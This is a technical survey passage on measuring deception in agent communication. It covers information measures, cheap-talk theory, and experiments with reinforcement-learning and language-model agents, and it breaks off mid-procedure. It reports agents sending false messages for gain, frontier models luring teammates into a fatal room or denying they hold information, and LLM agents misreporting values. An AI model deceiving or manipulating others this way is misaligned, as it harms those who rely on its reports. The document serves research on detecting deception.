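An agent shows **positive listening** if some message from another agent changes its behaviour:

‖π(o, 0) − π(o, m)‖ > 0 for some message m

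Here π(o, m) is the listener's policy when it observes o and receives message m, 0 is a blank message, and the distance is between the listener's expected courses of action.

An agent's messages can carry information about its next action even when no other agent receives them. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent sends a symbol and then picks an action, and payoffs depend on both agents' actions. The payoffs changed every round, and both agents could see them. In the smallest games, with two actions each, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202. When the researchers trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, the figure was 0.198.

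This happened because each agent's message and action came from separate output layers on top of the same hidden layers. To choose good actions, the hidden layers had to separate situations that called for different actions. The messages reflected some of this separation even when the message layer's weights were random. With an untrained message layer, the mutual information was 0.171, but it fell to 0.028 when messages and actions came from completely separate networks.

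The agents mostly ignored each other's messages. When the researchers changed only the message, the effect on the other agent's choice of action was within 2% of the lowest possible value in 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. This may be because the messages added little information. Probes could predict the opponent's action about as well without its message, since the payoffs already revealed it.

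A scout that has to walk somewhere itself could acquire the same kind of accidental signal. Its hidden state would represent the site to guide its own movements, and its symbol would vary with the site as a by-product. Whether X or Y went with A would depend on the initial weights. If an experimenter applied the allies' dictionary, the scout could seem to lie consistently, even though its receivers had never responded to its symbols.

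Correlating messages with the receiver's actions across episodes can fail to detect listening. Suppose A is on the receiver's left in half the episodes and on its right in the others. A receiver that follows every message will turn left equally often after X and after Y, so the correlation is zero. Lowe and colleagues raise this objection to a measure used in earlier work, and recommend changing the message within a single situation instead. They also warn against blanking the channel, since a network may behave strangely when given an input that was absent from its training. Swapping X for Y avoids this problem because the receiver was trained on both symbols.

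### An inverted code carries just as much information

Measures of information can't tell an honest code from a dishonest one. The mutual information between the site S and the message M is

I(S; M) = Σ p(s, m) log₂ [p(s, m) / (p(s) p(m))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of a site and a symbol. With equally likely sites, an honest scout produces the pairs (A, X) and (B, Y), each with probability 1/2. Each pair contributes ½ log₂(½ / ¼) = ½, so the total is 1 bit. A scout that inverts the code produces (A, Y) and (B, X) instead, again with probability 1/2 each, and the total is again 1 bit.

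Mutual information doesn't depend on which symbol goes with which site. A classifier trained to predict the site from the symbol has the same limitation, because it would reach 100% accuracy on either scout. High mutual information shows that someone who knew which symbol the scout uses for each site could recover the site, but the actual receiver may not know this.

To tell the codes apart, we need a measure that depends on the receiver. Let r(s | m) be the probability that a particular receiver assigns to site s after message m. If s is the true site, then log₂[r(s | m) / p(s)] measures how far the message moved the receiver towards the truth, in bits. A receiver that trusts the allies' code with probability 0.9 gains log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.85 bits from an honest message and log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = −2.32 bits from an inverted one. The negative value means that the inverted message moved this receiver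 away from the truth, even though it still provides one bit to anyone who knows the scout's code.

### How false messages erode a code

Now suppose that a share q of scouts invert the code and the receiver can't tell which ones. If the sites are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives its confidence in the usual reading of X:

P(A | X) = ½(1 − q) / [½(1 − q) + ½q] = 1 − q

The average information in a message is then 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

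| Share inverting, q | Confidence in the usual reading | Information per message (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

As the fraction q of scouts that invert the code rises toward 0.5, the information in a message falls faster than the receiver's confidence in the usual reading. At q = 0.25, that reading is still right three times out of four, but a message carries less than a fifth of a bit. At q = 0.5, it carries no information. Above that, a receiver that has adapted should read X as B. At q = 1, the population has a new code, which would mislead only a receiver still using the old one.

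If the sites aren't equally likely, messages can stop affecting the receiver's actions well before q reaches 0.5. Suppose the resource is at A four times out of five. At q = 0.2, a receiver that hears Y has no reason to prefer either site. When q is higher than that, it does best to walk to A whatever it hears. Yet at q = 0.3, the probability it assigns to A should still be 0.90 after X and 0.63 after Y. An experimenter who watched only where it walked would conclude that it attached no meaning to the messages. A probe on the receiver might show that it did, if the network still tracked the difference in probability after that difference had stopped affecting its reward.

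A receiver can know exactly how common false messages are and still be misled by one. In an example from a comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, 49% of a population is good and 51% is evil. Only some of the evil people lie, and these liars make up 2% of the population. When a stranger claims to be good, the probability that the stranger is good rises from 0.49 to 0.96. If the stranger is an evil liar, the receiver is now more confident in a false belief, as the liar wanted.

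When there are more than two possible states, a message can raise the receiver's probability for the true state and still mislead them. In another comment, a seeker is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two-thirds of witnesses give the true direction, and the rest give the opposite one. The object is in the north, but a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because the witness might be hostile. But the probability for south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, so the seeker walks away from the object. An experimenter who scored only the probability of the true state would count this message as helpful.

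### Coarse messages from a biased sender

In the mixed scout game, the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is an ally or a rival. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which began the economic theory of cheap talk, instead assumes that the receiver knows exactly how the sender's interests differ from its own. Cheap talk consists of messages that are free, unverifiable and not binding.

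In the standard example, the sender observes a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message. The receiver then picks a number y. The receiver's loss is (y − θ)², so it wants y to equal θ. The sender's loss is (y − θ − b)², so it wants y to equal θ + b, where b is the bias.

Exact reporting can't last. If b = 0.1 and the receiver believed every report, a sender that saw 0.3 would report 0.4. The receiver would expect this and subtract 0.1, which would give the sender a reason to exaggerate further. Sobel and Crawford showed that in equilibrium the sender divides the range into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains θ. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired errors in the original proof, but the theorem stands.)

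With b = 0.1 there can be two intervals, which we can work out by hand. Call the boundary a. On hearing "low" the receiver picks the middle of the lower interval, a/2, and on hearing "high" it picks (1 + a)/2. A sender exactly at the boundary must be indifferent, so its ideal number, a + 0.1, has to lie halfway between these two choices:

(1 + 2a) / 4 = a + 0.1, so a = 0.3

"Low" therefore covers 0 to 0.3 and leads to 0.15, while "high" covers 0.3 to 1 and leads to 0.65. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that, for a bias b, the largest possible number of intervals is the largest whole number N for which 2bN(N − 1) < 1. A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the messages convey no information.

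These messages are coarse, but they are true if we read them as intervals. Sobel makes this point too, although under his relabelling argument the same behaviour can also be read as dishonest. A true message can still be damaging, which Sobel defines as leading the receiver to a worse decision than another available message would have. Suppose θ is 0.35 and the sender says "high". The receiver picks 0.65, which is off by 0.30. If the sender had said "low", the receiver would have picked 0.15, which is off by only 0.20.

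A probe might correctly decode 0.35 from such a sender while the receiver chooses 0.65. The receiver has inferred only that θ is between 0.3 and 1, so the decoded value should be compared with that whole range. Comparing it with 0.65 would suggest a large mismatch, even though 0.35 is within the range.

### A reinforcement learner as the biased sender

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that would last if agents reached it, but a learning algorithm may never reach one. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) puts a reinforcement learner in the sender's place. The learner had 21 messages for reporting which of 21 evenly spaced states between 0 and 1 had occurred. It kept a table with the estimated payoff of each message in each state, usually sent the message with the highest estimate, and occasionally sent a random one. The receiver didn't have to learn, because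 it had access to the sender's current policy. It always picked the average of the states that could have produced the message, weighted by their probabilities.

With no bias, the sender and receiver had the same interests. The researchers scored the outcome from 0 for useless messages to 1 for complete information, and proved that any code the learner settled on would score at least 0.98. In 1,000 simulations that started from useless messages, scores ranged from 0.980 to 0.995. The learner never ended with a perfect code, even when it started with one.

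The reason is that the sender explores by sometimes sending random messages. Any message might be one of these, so the receiver hedges by choosing a number slightly closer to 0.5 than the message suggests. A sender that sees a low state can correct for this by sending the message for an even lower one. As the sender does this for more states, each message near the ends of the range comes to cover several states. So a sender can learn to exaggerate even when it has nothing to gain from misleading the receiver. An experimenter who read each message literally would find mismatches with the states the sender saw, and might suspect deception.

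With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, the learner never settled. Calvano and colleagues proved that none of the equilibria in their version of the game are stable under this kind of learning once the bias exceeds 0.025. In the simulations, the highest states shared one or a few messages, as the equilibrium theory would suggest. Below them, the code kept changing in a cycle that the researchers call an "escalator":

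1. Each state gains by using the message of a state above it, since the sender wants a higher number.
2. The message that belonged to the lowest state falls out of use, apart from random exploration.
3. Because it now comes equally from every state, the receiver responds to it with a number near 0.5.
4. States near the middle find this response attractive and take over the message, and the cycle continues.

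In the standard game, equilibrium messages can divide the states into at most two intervals at either bias. The learner's messages were much more precise than that, except at the top of the range, where states shared messages, and both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls the equilibrium bound a hard limit that no architecture can exceed, and argues that an informative code that isn't an equilibrium won't survive training. In these simulations no particular code survived, but informative communication continued, so the bound seems to apply to codes that stay fixed.

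The sender is always trying to inflate its reports, but the receiver's beliefs are right on average because it always knows the sender's current policy perfectly. Calvano and colleagues expect messages to be less informative if the receiver adapts more slowly than the sender, though they have not tested this. They also caution that their sender is a simple table with no hidden state to probe, and that a neural network might behave differently. Still, the shift in the code during training is a reason to pair senders and receivers from the same point in training. Otherwise, the receiver may misread messages that it would have understood at the sender's stage of training.

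Symbols can have meanings before learning begins. In some variations, Calvano and colleagues assumed a natural vocabulary, with one obvious message for each state, and either slightly reduced the sender's payoff for departing from it or included some receivers that took messages literally. The learner then tended to adopt this vocabulary. *Meaning in Communication Games* (Blume, 2021) likewise treats the sharing of a language as a matter of degree. When agents share a language, a message can also be read by its ordinary meaning, but the actual receiver may still interpret it differently.

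### Choosing a reading for a probe experiment

We need the actual receiver's reading of a message to tell whether it misled them, and the allies' usage to tell whether a scout departed from a convention. The experimenter should fix the reading before looking at the rival's messages and report which one they used. Otherwise, someone could make a consistent rival look honest or deceptive by choosing what Y means afterwards.

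To measure the receiver's reading, the experimenter can take the receiver from the same point in training as the scout and swap the symbols it receives in many different situations. If its choices barely change, the experimenter can use a probe on its hidden state to check whether its beliefs change. If they don't, the receiver has no reading of the symbol, and there is no mismatch to report. To measure the allies' usage, the experimenter needs episodes with cooperative scouts only. Some researchers also use such episodes to train a separate network to interpret messages.

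An experimenter should measure what a scout's symbols mean without using the scout's own hidden state. Suppose the experimenter instead fits a classifier that translates a rival scout's symbols into whatever the probe decodes from that scout. If the rival sends Y whenever the probe finds A, the classifier learns that Y means A. The translated signal then matches the probe's output in every episode, including those in which the receiver walked to B.

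The receiver may also read a signal differently from how the allies use it. If a rival scout sends a Y that is false by the allies' code, but the receiver goes to A anyway, the experimenter should report both that the scout broke the convention and that it misled nobody.

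## Experiments that check messages against known private information

The designer of a simulated game has a record of everything the sender saw, so they can check a message against that record without examining the sender's network. A mismatch could still be an honest error, or the sender could be using a different code from the one the designer assumes, so an experiment needs another way to rule these out.

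### One self-interested agent in a cooperative team

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a team of agents to cooperate and froze their networks. They then replaced one member with a new agent and trained it only on its own reward. The other agents had therefore learned how to communicate before a self-interested agent joined them.

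The agents move around a grid, and each sees only the cells near it. A convolutional network f turns agent i's observation z_i into a vector x_i = f(z_i), and this vector is the message. Agents within range of each other exchange vectors, which a graph neural network (a network that passes information along the links between neighbours) then combines. After K rounds of passing, agent i has

Σ_k [S^k X]_i H_k, for k = 0, 1, …, K

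where X contains all the agents' vectors, S shows who is in range of whom, and the learned matrices H_k weight what arrives after k steps. Further layers turn the result into probabilities for moving in each direction or waiting.

There were three tasks:

- **Coverage:** six agents explore a 24 × 24 grid with obstacles on 40% of its cells. An agent earns 1 for entering a cell that nobody has visited yet.
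- **Split coverage:** a wall with a single gap divides the grid into two halves. The six agents start on the left, and only new cells on the right earn reward.
- **Path planning:** sixteen agents share a 12 × 12 grid laid out like a warehouse. Each earns 1 for every step it spends at its own goal, and no two agents can occupy the same cell.

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained the team on the sum of everyone's returns. They then trained the self-interested agent, n, by changing only its own weights θ_n, in the direction

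E[Σ_j ∇_θn log π_j(a_j | z) · A_n]

Here A_n is the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was for agent n than expected. The sum covers every agent j, including the frozen ones. When a teammate's action goes better than expected for agent n, the update changes agent n's message to make that action more likely. The reward has no term for deception, but the algorithm directly trains the message to influence the other agents' actions.

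The table shows average returns per agent over 100 episodes.

| Task | Whose return | Self-interested agent can't send | It can send | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Self-interested agent | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Coverage | Rest of the team | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Split coverage | Self-interested agent | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Split coverage | Rest of the team | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
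| Path planning | Self-interested agent | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| Path planning | Rest of the team | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Being able to send messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. Without messages, it did worse than its average teammate in all three tasks, so selfish movement alone doesn't explain its success. Returns varied a lot between episodes, especially in path planning, where the silent agent's standard deviation (19.8) was larger than its average return.

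A control experiment tested whether the effect depended on competition. Blumenkamp and Prorok put the self-interested agent in one half of a divided map and its teammates in the other, and left the communication links intact. The agent could no longer gain by keeping the others away from cells it wanted, and its messages no longer affected any agent's return. The earlier gains are therefore unlikely to be a general side effect of adding a new sender. However, the control removed the incentive to mislead without reversing it, and returns alone can't show whether the agent's messages had become true.

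The team recovered most of its losses when it resumed training alongside the self-interested agent. The self-interested agent then earned less on average than it had when it couldn't send messages. Its earlier success had depended on receivers that kept responding as if every message came from a cooperative teammate.

### Reading the self-interested agent's messages

To find out what the messages conveyed, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an "interpreter", a convolutional network that reconstructs the sender's observation from a message. They trained it on 50,000 samples from cooperative agents only, then applied it to messages from all the agents and compared each reconstruction with the sender's actual observation.

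They scored the interpreter by mean average precision, which here measures how well it ranks map cells that are covered, or that hold the goal, above other cells. In all three tasks, the score was significantly higher for the cooperative agents than for the self-interested one. In the examples they show, the cooperative agents' messages decode to accurate maps, while the self-interested agent's messages decode to false coverage maps in the coverage tasks and to a false goal in path planning.

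The interpreter assigns each message the meaning it has when the allies use it. This is sensible here because the receivers were frozen and couldn't learn a new code, so the self-interested agent could only exploit the responses they already had.

Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained another interpreter to reconstruct each receiving agent's estimate of the area the whole team had covered. It used the output of the graph network, which combines the agent's own observation with the incoming messages. When the self-interested agent sent messages, its teammates' estimates became wrong. This result shows almost directly how the receivers interpreted the messages, and is stronger evidence of deception than the low reconstruction score.

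A low score could arise in several ways. The self-interested agent might send a vector that a teammate would send in another situation, a false message in the ordinary sense. It might encode its true observation in a way the interpreter never learned to read. Or it might send vectors unlike any the cooperative agents produce. The interpreter's output would then be arbitrary, and the receivers might react as image classifiers do to carefully chosen noise. Training could easily have produced such vectors, since it rewarded only their effect on the other agents' actions.

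An experimenter could separate these cases by measuring how far each of the agent's vectors is from the nearest cooperative vectors. A vector close to what a teammate sends when the cells to the east are covered amounts to a false report that they are covered. A vector far from all cooperative vectors is better described as interference.

None of these measurements shows what the self-interested agent itself represents. That would require a new decoder fitted to this agent's own vectors and observations, which Blumenkamp and Prorok don't report. Such a decoder would have a good chance of working, because the agent's own vector (the k = 0 term in the formula above) is the only route from its observation to its actions. To navigate, the agent presumably has to encode the obstacles, the cells it has covered or its goal in the same vector that misleads its teammates.

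If the new decoder recovered the true map from messages that the cooperative interpreter read as a false one, the agent would have retained the true map while signaling a false one in its team's code. If the new decoder also failed, the agent might have discarded the information. Its messages would still have misled the team for its own gain, but it would be wrong to say that it represented the true map while reporting a false one.

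The comparison is also harder to interpret because this architecture uses the same vector as both the hidden state and the message. A decoder fitted to the self-interested agent therefore both probes its private information and translates its messages. The two decoders would disagree only because they were fitted to different senders. An agent with a separate output layer for messages would allow a cleaner test, since the experimenter could probe the state before that layer and read the message after it.

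Even without the missing decoder, miscoordination is a poor explanation for these results. The messages gave the receivers false estimates and raised the sender's return, and the training rule strengthened them because of their effect on the receivers. This meets the functional definitions of deception. The sender is also unlikely to have been mistaken about the map, because the simulator gave each agent an exact observation and random mistakes wouldn't double the sender's return.

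### Measuring what the receivers believed

Private information can also be about the sender itself, such as which side it is on. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, built a hidden-role game, Rescue the General. In the main scenario, four blue players know where a general is and must work together to drag him to the edge of the map. One red player must find and shoot him, and one green player earns points by harvesting trees. Only red can see the other players' roles, and players can't send messages, so blue has to infer roles from how players move and shoot.

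In half of their training runs, Aitchison and colleagues gave red a bonus for misleading behaviour. The bonus was −log ρ, where

ρ = π_true(a | h) / Σ_z π_z(a | h) P(z)

The numerator is the probability that a player with red's true role would take action a after history h. The denominator averages this probability over all roles z, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each role is. Suppose a red player would take some action with probability 0.6, and the average over roles is 0.3. Then ρ = 2, so a Bayesian observer who saw the action would double its probability for "red", and the bonus is −0.69. If a red player would take the action with probability 0.1 and the average is still 0.3, then ρ = 1/3 and the bonus is +1.10. Red can't see what the others believe, so an extra network module learned to estimate it during training.

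Four runs used the bonus and four did not. At the end of training, blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 ± 0.08 to players' true roles when red had trained with the bonus, and 0.707 ± 0.07 when it had not (95% confidence intervals). A blue player that knew its own role and guessed the others from the team sizes would score 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deceptive red players made blue worse at predicting roles than if blue had observed nothing during the game.

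The data are too uncertain to support that conclusion. The intervals run from 0.537 to 0.697 and from 0.637 to 0.777, so they overlap, and both contain 0.659. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference. But the difference is 0.090, with a margin of roughly √(0.08² + 0.07²) = 0.106 if we treat the two groups as independent, so it could be zero. A real effect is still plausible, because the result is in the expected direction and the experiment had only four runs per group, but its size is unclear.

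A score below 0.659 would also be odd for a well-trained predictor. The module that predicted roles was trained on the players' true roles, so it could have scored 0.659 using the team sizes alone. A lower score may mean that its predictions lagged behind red's changing behaviour, or it may be due to chance.

The module also had separate weights from the policy that controlled the blue player, so its predictions show what a network could infer from blue's observations. The policy itself may have tracked the roles better or worse. A probe on the policy's own LSTM would come closer to measuring what the receiver inferred.

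Red is unlikely to have been mistaken about its own role, since its observation included its team colour. The network also had a separate output for each role, so the researchers could record what the same agent would have done in the same situation if it had a different role and incentive.

Miscoordination is also an unlikely explanation, because red got a bonus directly for misleading others. These runs therefore can't show whether deception would arise without a bonus, and red didn't learn to deceive in the runs that lacked one. Misleading others didn't help red much. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, where a loss scores −10, and blue eventually did equally well against both kinds of opponent.

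The green player increasingly behaved in ways that the measure counts as deceptive, although it never received the bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to imitate green, so green had to avoid looking green to keep blue from mistaking it for an enemy and attacking. The measure counts any behaviour that is untypical of the player's true role, whatever the reason for it.

### False reports and copying errors

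Language-model agents usually receive their private information as text and pass it on as text, so an experimenter can compare the two directly. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a game with two exploring drones. In each round, a coordinator chooses four map cells, each worth −1, 0, 1 or 2, and tells Agent 1 their values. Agent 1 reports the values to Agent 2, which has no other source of information. Agent 2 picks a cell, then Agent 1 picks from the remaining cells. Both agents have instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

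Over eight runs of four rounds, Agent 1 misreported 72 of 128 values, or 56.25%. The rate ranged from 37.5% to 75% between runs. In one published example, the first round went like this:

| Cell | True value | Value reported to Agent 2 | Who picked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| (0,1) | −1 | −1 | Nobody |
| (0,2) | 1 | 2 | Agent 2 |
| (1,2) | 2 | 0 | Agent 1 |

If Agent 1 had reported the true values, Agent 2 would presumably have picked the cell worth 2 and left Agent 1 the cell worth 1. The team scores 3 either way, but the false report gives Agent 1 the larger share, which is what its two objectives reward.

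Huang and colleagues count any difference from the true value as a misreport, so their rate includes mistakes. They report no version of this game in which Agent 1 has nothing to gain. In another of their experiments, language models distorted information even without a conflict of interest. Three agents in turn converted a technical report into an advertisement, and only the first saw the report. A GPT-5 judge scored the distortion from 1 (none) to 10 (fabrication), and the averages for five products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. But advertising invites exaggeration, and copying four small numbers should be much easier.

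The direction of the errors is better evidence of deception. The most common changes were from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 2, and in every round of the published example, Agent 2 picked a cell worth 1 that Agent 1 had reported as 2. Random copying errors would rarely favour Agent 1 so consistently. But some false reports had no obvious use. In the last round of the example, Agent 1 reported a hazard worth −1 as worth 1, although it had already offered Agent 2 a cell it claimed was worth 2. Agent 1 may therefore have falsified fewer than 56.25% of its reports for its own benefit.

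A simple control would make Agent 2's score the secondary objective for both agents. If Agent 1 still swapped 1s and 2s, personal gain could not be the reason. The experimenter could also ask Agent 1 to state the values privately before it writes to Agent 2, to check that it has read them correctly.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces a benchmark that first uses a neutral test, in 112 customer-service cases, to confirm that the agent knows what a customer is entitled to. It then gives the agent an incentive to deny the entitlement and records whether the agent makes false claims. The test is called a "probe", but it examines the agent's behavior rather than classifying its activations. If the agent passes, a later denial is unlikely to come from ignorance, though the agent could still lose track of the fact during a long conversation.

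### Luring and withholding

A sender can also mislead by suggesting a bad plan or saying nothing. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tested eight frontier language models in a game with four agents and four rooms. Three rooms hold food and the fourth is the "death room". Only one agent knows which room this is, and the others don't know that anyone does. The agents have 35 seconds to send messages, then another 35 to commit to a room.

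An agent scores 2 if it is alone in a food room, 1 if it shares with one other agent, 0 if it shares with two or more, and −1 in the death room. If everyone avoids the death room, at least two agents must share, and the best possible total is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6. If one agent enters it and the others spread out, the total is 5, but each of the other three gets 2. The informed agent therefore benefits if someone else enters the death room, even though the group does worse.

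Each model was the informed agent in 49 runs. Three other language models labelled the messages without being told which room was the death room or which agent was informed. Casey and colleagues then used fixed rules to combine these labels with the facts of the game, and classified 73% of runs as deceptive. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra (95% confidence interval 2% to 17%) and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

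These rates depend on a broad definition. Casey and colleagues call an agent deceptive if it neither shares information that the others need nor uses it to help them. Two very different kinds of behaviour account for almost all the deceptive runs:

- **Luring** means proposing the death room to another agent. Claude Opus 5 did this in 90% of its runs and Claude Fable 5 in 82%.
- **Withholding** means staying silent, or endorsing a plan that puts another agent in the death room. This was Grok 4.6's most common behaviour, at 69%.

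Only one run contained a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge, so a narrow definition of lying would leave almost no cases to count. A proposal such as "you take the left room" isn't true or false, but the receiver will probably infer that the sender has no reason to think the room is dangerous. That inference conflicts with what the informed agent has been told, so luring counts as a mismatch if we interpret the message as the receiver would.

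The results suggest that the luring was more than careless planning. With four agents and four rooms, any plan that gives each agent its own room sends someone to the death room. If such plans were random, the informed agent would be alone in a food room 75% of the time, but this happened in 91% of all runs. The informed agents also generally used what they had been told when choosing their own rooms, so they had probably not misread or forgotten it.

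Withholding is harder to interpret because the prompt describes the informed agent's knowledge as secret, so a silent agent may be following that instruction. The game also runs in real time, so slower models have fewer chances to speak, and some messages arrive late or incomplete. Casey and colleagues checked for delivery problems by classifying each run twice, once from everything the informed agent wrote and once from what the others received. The two classifications differed in only 13 of 392 runs, which rules out lost messages as a major cause of the high rates but doesn't explain why an agent wrote nothing.

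In another version of the game, all the agents learn that one of them knows the death room, but not which agent it is. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but outright false statements appeared in 42 runs, up from one. In 39 of these runs, the informed agent denied having the information when asked. These denials are the clearest cases of deception in the study, because the agent had received the information from the game and the question left little room for misunderstanding.

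Emphasising the harm had much less effect. When the informed agent's instructions added that the death room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5 changed substantially, from 100% to 76%. Neither variation changed the scoring, so the study doesn't show whether the models would behave differently if deception no longer benefited them. It isn't clear that deception helped even in the original game, since honest informed agents got a food room to themselves about as often as deceptive ones.

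Honesty made so little difference partly because the other agents often ignored warnings. Even when the informed agent named the death room, someone entered it in 81% of runs, compared with 95% of other runs. Agents that openly doubted an honest warning entered the room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those that didn't. A receiver can therefore act on a false belief even after hearing the truth, so its choice of room alone doesn't show that the sender misled it.

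Casey and colleagues also altered the internal activations of one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, which deceived in 86% of runs without intervention. Adding a direction associated with honesty reduced this to 0% at the highest strength, and a form of honesty training reduced it to 6%. The strongest steering also cut the share of runs in which the informed agent had a food room to itself from 80% to 27%. This suggests that honesty put the informed agent at a real disadvantage when the receivers believed its warnings, although they also responded faster than it did and could claim rooms first.

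### Deceptive messages without a conflict of interest

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where agents gather resources and can write to each other freely. The prompts gave each agent a goal in the form of a story and never mentioned deception or strategy. The share of messages counted as deceptive was highest with fully aligned goals, at 28.65%, compared with 21.65% with competing goals and 19.31% with a mixture. A scoring method that detects strategic deception should find little of it among agents with the same goals.

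Aligned agents might still have reasons to mislead each other, such as to hide a shortage or avoid blame. But many of these messages could be mistakes or failures to coordinate. An agent might promise to deliver food, discover that it has none left, and appear to have lied. Fabrication rose two- to sevenfold from early to late rounds as the settlement's resources ran out. This fits both explanations, because scarcity gives agents more to hide and makes more honest promises impossible to keep.

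The agents' private plans provide some evidence of whether their deception was deliberate. Shi and colleagues separated premeditated deception, which the agent planned privately beforehand, from impulsive deception. Aligned agents had 4.23 impulsive rounds for every premeditated one, so about 81% of their deceptive rounds had no such plan. An honest mistake would also produce a false message without a plan to deceive. Competing agents had 4.01 premeditated rounds for every impulsive one. The two groups had similar rates of deception per message, but judging by their stated plans, the competing agents' deception was much more often deliberate.

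The rates per message are also misleading because competing agents withdrew from communication and hoarded resources. If aligned agents sent one message in each of 90 rounds out of 100, and competing agents did so in 30, the reported rates would imply about 26 deceptive messages from the aligned agents and about 6 from the competing agents. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found a much larger gap between the groups when they counted deception per opportunity (an effect size of 2.22) than per message (0.65).

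Across the three groups, the competing agents sent no deceptive messages in 61% to 93% of premeditated rounds, because they carried out their plans by withholding information. Silence leaves no message to check, so the experimenter would need to compare it with what the same agent tells a receiver when sharing the information is in its interest.

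## What can be decoded from recurrent and transformer agents

A simulator's records show what a sender observed, but not what its network retained. Researchers have used the internal activations of trained networks to recover facts an agent observed, probabilities for facts it couldn't see, and other agents' destinations. Comparing knowledge with messages requires the observed fact from the sender and the probabilities from the receiver. The agents in these experiments had no reason to mislead each other, so the results show what decoders can recover and when they fail.

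### An agent's own observation

In all ten of Wu and Xiao's training runs, the GRU agents remembered their private states perfectly, presumably because their reward depended on those states throughout the episode. Each agent had a state s (0, 1 or 2), which it saw only at the first step, and a context number c. At every step, the agent chose one action that depended on its own state and another that depended on its partner's. For agent i with partner j, the correct action for the partner's state was

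a = (s_j + c_i + t) mod 3

where t is the step number. If the partner's state is 2 and the agent's context is 4, the correct action is 0 at step 3 and 1 at step 4. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by finding a good action and repeating it.

Probes for the partner's state were almost perfectly accurate after two rounds of messages, but over whole episodes the agents chose the correct action for that state 91.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% when messages were blocked. Most of the shortfall from 100% probably comes from the opening steps. An agent that is right a third of the time at the first step, 80% at the second and almost always after that would average about 91%.

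Wu and Xiao also tested the agents on context numbers that had never appeared in training. A receiver's hidden state still acquired the partner's state from the messages, but its actions were close to chance because training had never adjusted the weights for the new inputs. An experimenter who judged only by the receiver's actions would conclude that it had misunderstood the sender. In unfamiliar situations, a probe on the receiver may therefore be a better guide than its behaviour to what it understood from the messages.

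The gap between Wu and Xiao's probes for the intended token and the transmitted one is less informative than it seems. The layer that picks the token is a linear function of the hidden state, so a linear probe can reproduce that function. Noise replaced a quarter of the tokens after the network had computed the hidden state, so no probe of that state could have predicted the replacements. A probe that always predicted the intended token would match the transmitted one about three-quarters of the time, as theirs did. Decoding the scout's symbol from its hidden state would also show very little, because the symbol is computed from that state, so the experimenter has to decode the site instead.

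In the noisy version, each agent received a copy of its own token as transmitted. A probe on the agent's hidden state one step later could tell with 0.928 accuracy whether noise had changed the token, compared with 0.75 for always answering "unchanged". When the researchers forced the copy to differ from the intended token, the agent's probability of speaking at the next step rose by 0.23. In agents trained with copies from unrelated episodes, the same intervention barely changed that probability.

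These follow-up messages raised the receiver's accuracy about the sender's state by 0.11 compared with a token from another episode. For agents trained without useful feedback, the gain was about 0.06. A cooperative sender can therefore learn to correct a false impression caused by noise. A sender that gains from the receiver's mistake has no such reason to correct it, so the sender's reaction to a misreading might help an experimenter distinguish noise from deception.

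### Beliefs about facts an agent can't see

If the experimenter knows the rules of the environment, they can compute an agent's belief state, its probabilities for the facts it can't see, exactly. After action a and new observation o′, the belief b becomes

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each next state s′, based on the old belief and the transition probabilities T. The factor O then raises the probability of states that would make the new observation likely, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1.

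*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) tests whether recurrent networks learn to track this belief without being trained to. It trains single agents with recurrent Q-learning, in which the network estimates the return of each action from the history so far and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It then measures the mutual information between the hidden state and the exact belief. Mutual information captures any kind of dependence, whereas a linear probe detects only linear dependence.

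Computing mutual information directly is impractical for vectors of many continuous numbers, so Lambrechts and colleagues used the Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE):

1. Run the agent and record pairs (h, b), the hidden state and the exact belief at the same moment.
2. Create shuffled pairs by matching each hidden state with the belief from some other moment.
3. Train a separate network F, which gives every pair a score, to make this quantity as large as possible:

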